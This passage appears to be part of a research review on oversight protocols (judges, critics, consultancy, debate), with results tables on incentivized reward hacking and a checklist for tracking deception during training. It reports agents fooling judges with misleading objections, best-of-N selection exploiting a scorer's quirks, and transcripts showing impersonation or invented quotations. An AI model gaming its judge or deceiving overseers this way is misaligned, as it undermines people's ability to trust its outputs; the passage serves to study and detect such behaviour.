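| Judge alone, no flaw | 3.29 | 3.29 | 100% | 100% |
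| Judge alone, negligent | 2.78 | 1.73 | 43% | 25% |
| Consultancy, negligent | 2.70 | 2.35 | 71% | 67% |
| Critic, negligent | 2.95 | 2.87 | 91% | 91% |
| Critic, biased | 2.60 | 2.40 | 72% | 65% |

The incentive revealed a weakness that ordinary training had partly hidden. When the negligent judge worked alone, the true score fell from 2.78 to 1.73, but the judge's estimate only fell from 4.22 to 4.00. The critic protected the negligent judge but not the biased one, because the biased judge misjudged the comparison the critic asked it to make. A critic would also fail to protect people who misjudge which outcomes are good, however many facts it pointed out.

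The critic's strong result is partly due to the rules of the game. A reader pointed out in a comment that the most damaging critique names the bad word that actually limits the score, so a critic can't mislead the judge with an overly persuasive objection. The critics trained by Wells and colleagues defeated their judge with misleading objections of this kind. The reader suggested adding neutral words that a critic could pass off as bad.

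*Evaluating Oversight Robustness with Incentivized Reward Hacking* also gives a reason to doubt that best-of-N acts as a mild version of training. With the negligent judge and the incentive to deceive, selecting clues by best-of-N lowered the true score to 1.12, compared with 1.73 for the trained agent. The researchers suspect that selection exploited random quirks in how the guesser measured similarity. Best-of-N can therefore overstate the danger of reward hacking as well as understate it.

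### Extra rounds before and after training

Experiments with prompted agents give little reason to use more than one exchange. In the 2024 comparison across nine tasks, three rounds were no better than one. Elasky and colleagues also found no measurable benefit from rebuttals, but left open whether rebuttals would be useful in training. The other experiments suggest that the value of further exchanges depends on the judge and the task.

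| How the experimenters prepared the agents | Judge and task | Effect of adding a rebuttal |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions only | Five judges, programming and puzzles | No measurable change |
| Best-of-N selection | Single-word verdicts, programming and puzzles | Higher accuracy |
| Best-of-N selection | Single-word verdicts, Lean proofs | Lower accuracy |
| Training | Flash Lite with reasoning, mathematics | No advantage |
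| Training | Flash Lite without reasoning, mathematics | Steadier judge and higher accuracy |

In most of these rows, a rebuttal helped only when the judge couldn't reason for itself. The Lean result is an exception, where extra thinking by the proposer helped more than debate did. When Arcadia Alignment let a judge reason on the programming problems, its conclusions barely changed, so the pattern isn't firm. Experimenters who find no benefit from rebuttals in a prompted test should still include them in a training run if their judge is weak.

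### What to track during training

Two oversight protocols can look equally good at the start of training and diverge later, so a benchmark needs to measure them repeatedly. Experimenters should save the agent at regular intervals and test each saved version on questions it hasn't trained on.

| Measure | Warning sign |
|---|---|
| Reward and accuracy | Reward rises while accuracy stalls or falls |
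| The judge's Matthews coefficient | It declines from one version to the next |
| Wrong acceptances | They increase, so the proposer may be fooling the judge |
| Wrong rejections | They increase, so the critic may be fooling the judge |
| Length of each message | Critiques keep growing, or the judge's explanations shrink |
| A sample of transcripts | Impersonation, invented quotations or sudden changes of position |

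The win rate between the current proposer and critic can stay level while both improve or while both get better at deception, so Kenton and colleagues also matched each version against slightly earlier and later opponents. These matches suggested that both roles stopped improving about 40% of the way through training, roughly when accuracy levelled off.

Measuring reward on new questions can't replace measuring accuracy. In the Gemini study, judge rewards carried over to unseen problems better than answer-key rewards did, perhaps because a trick that fools the judge works on almost any question, while mathematical skill is more specific. Agents also hacked the judge sooner when they trained on a fifth of the problems, so a small pilot may make a protocol look worse than it would at full scale.

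Experimenters should choose the length of training in advance and report both final and peak accuracy. They should repeat each protocol with several random seeds and include a run with a fixed critic, which would show whether the critic has to learn alongside the proposer.
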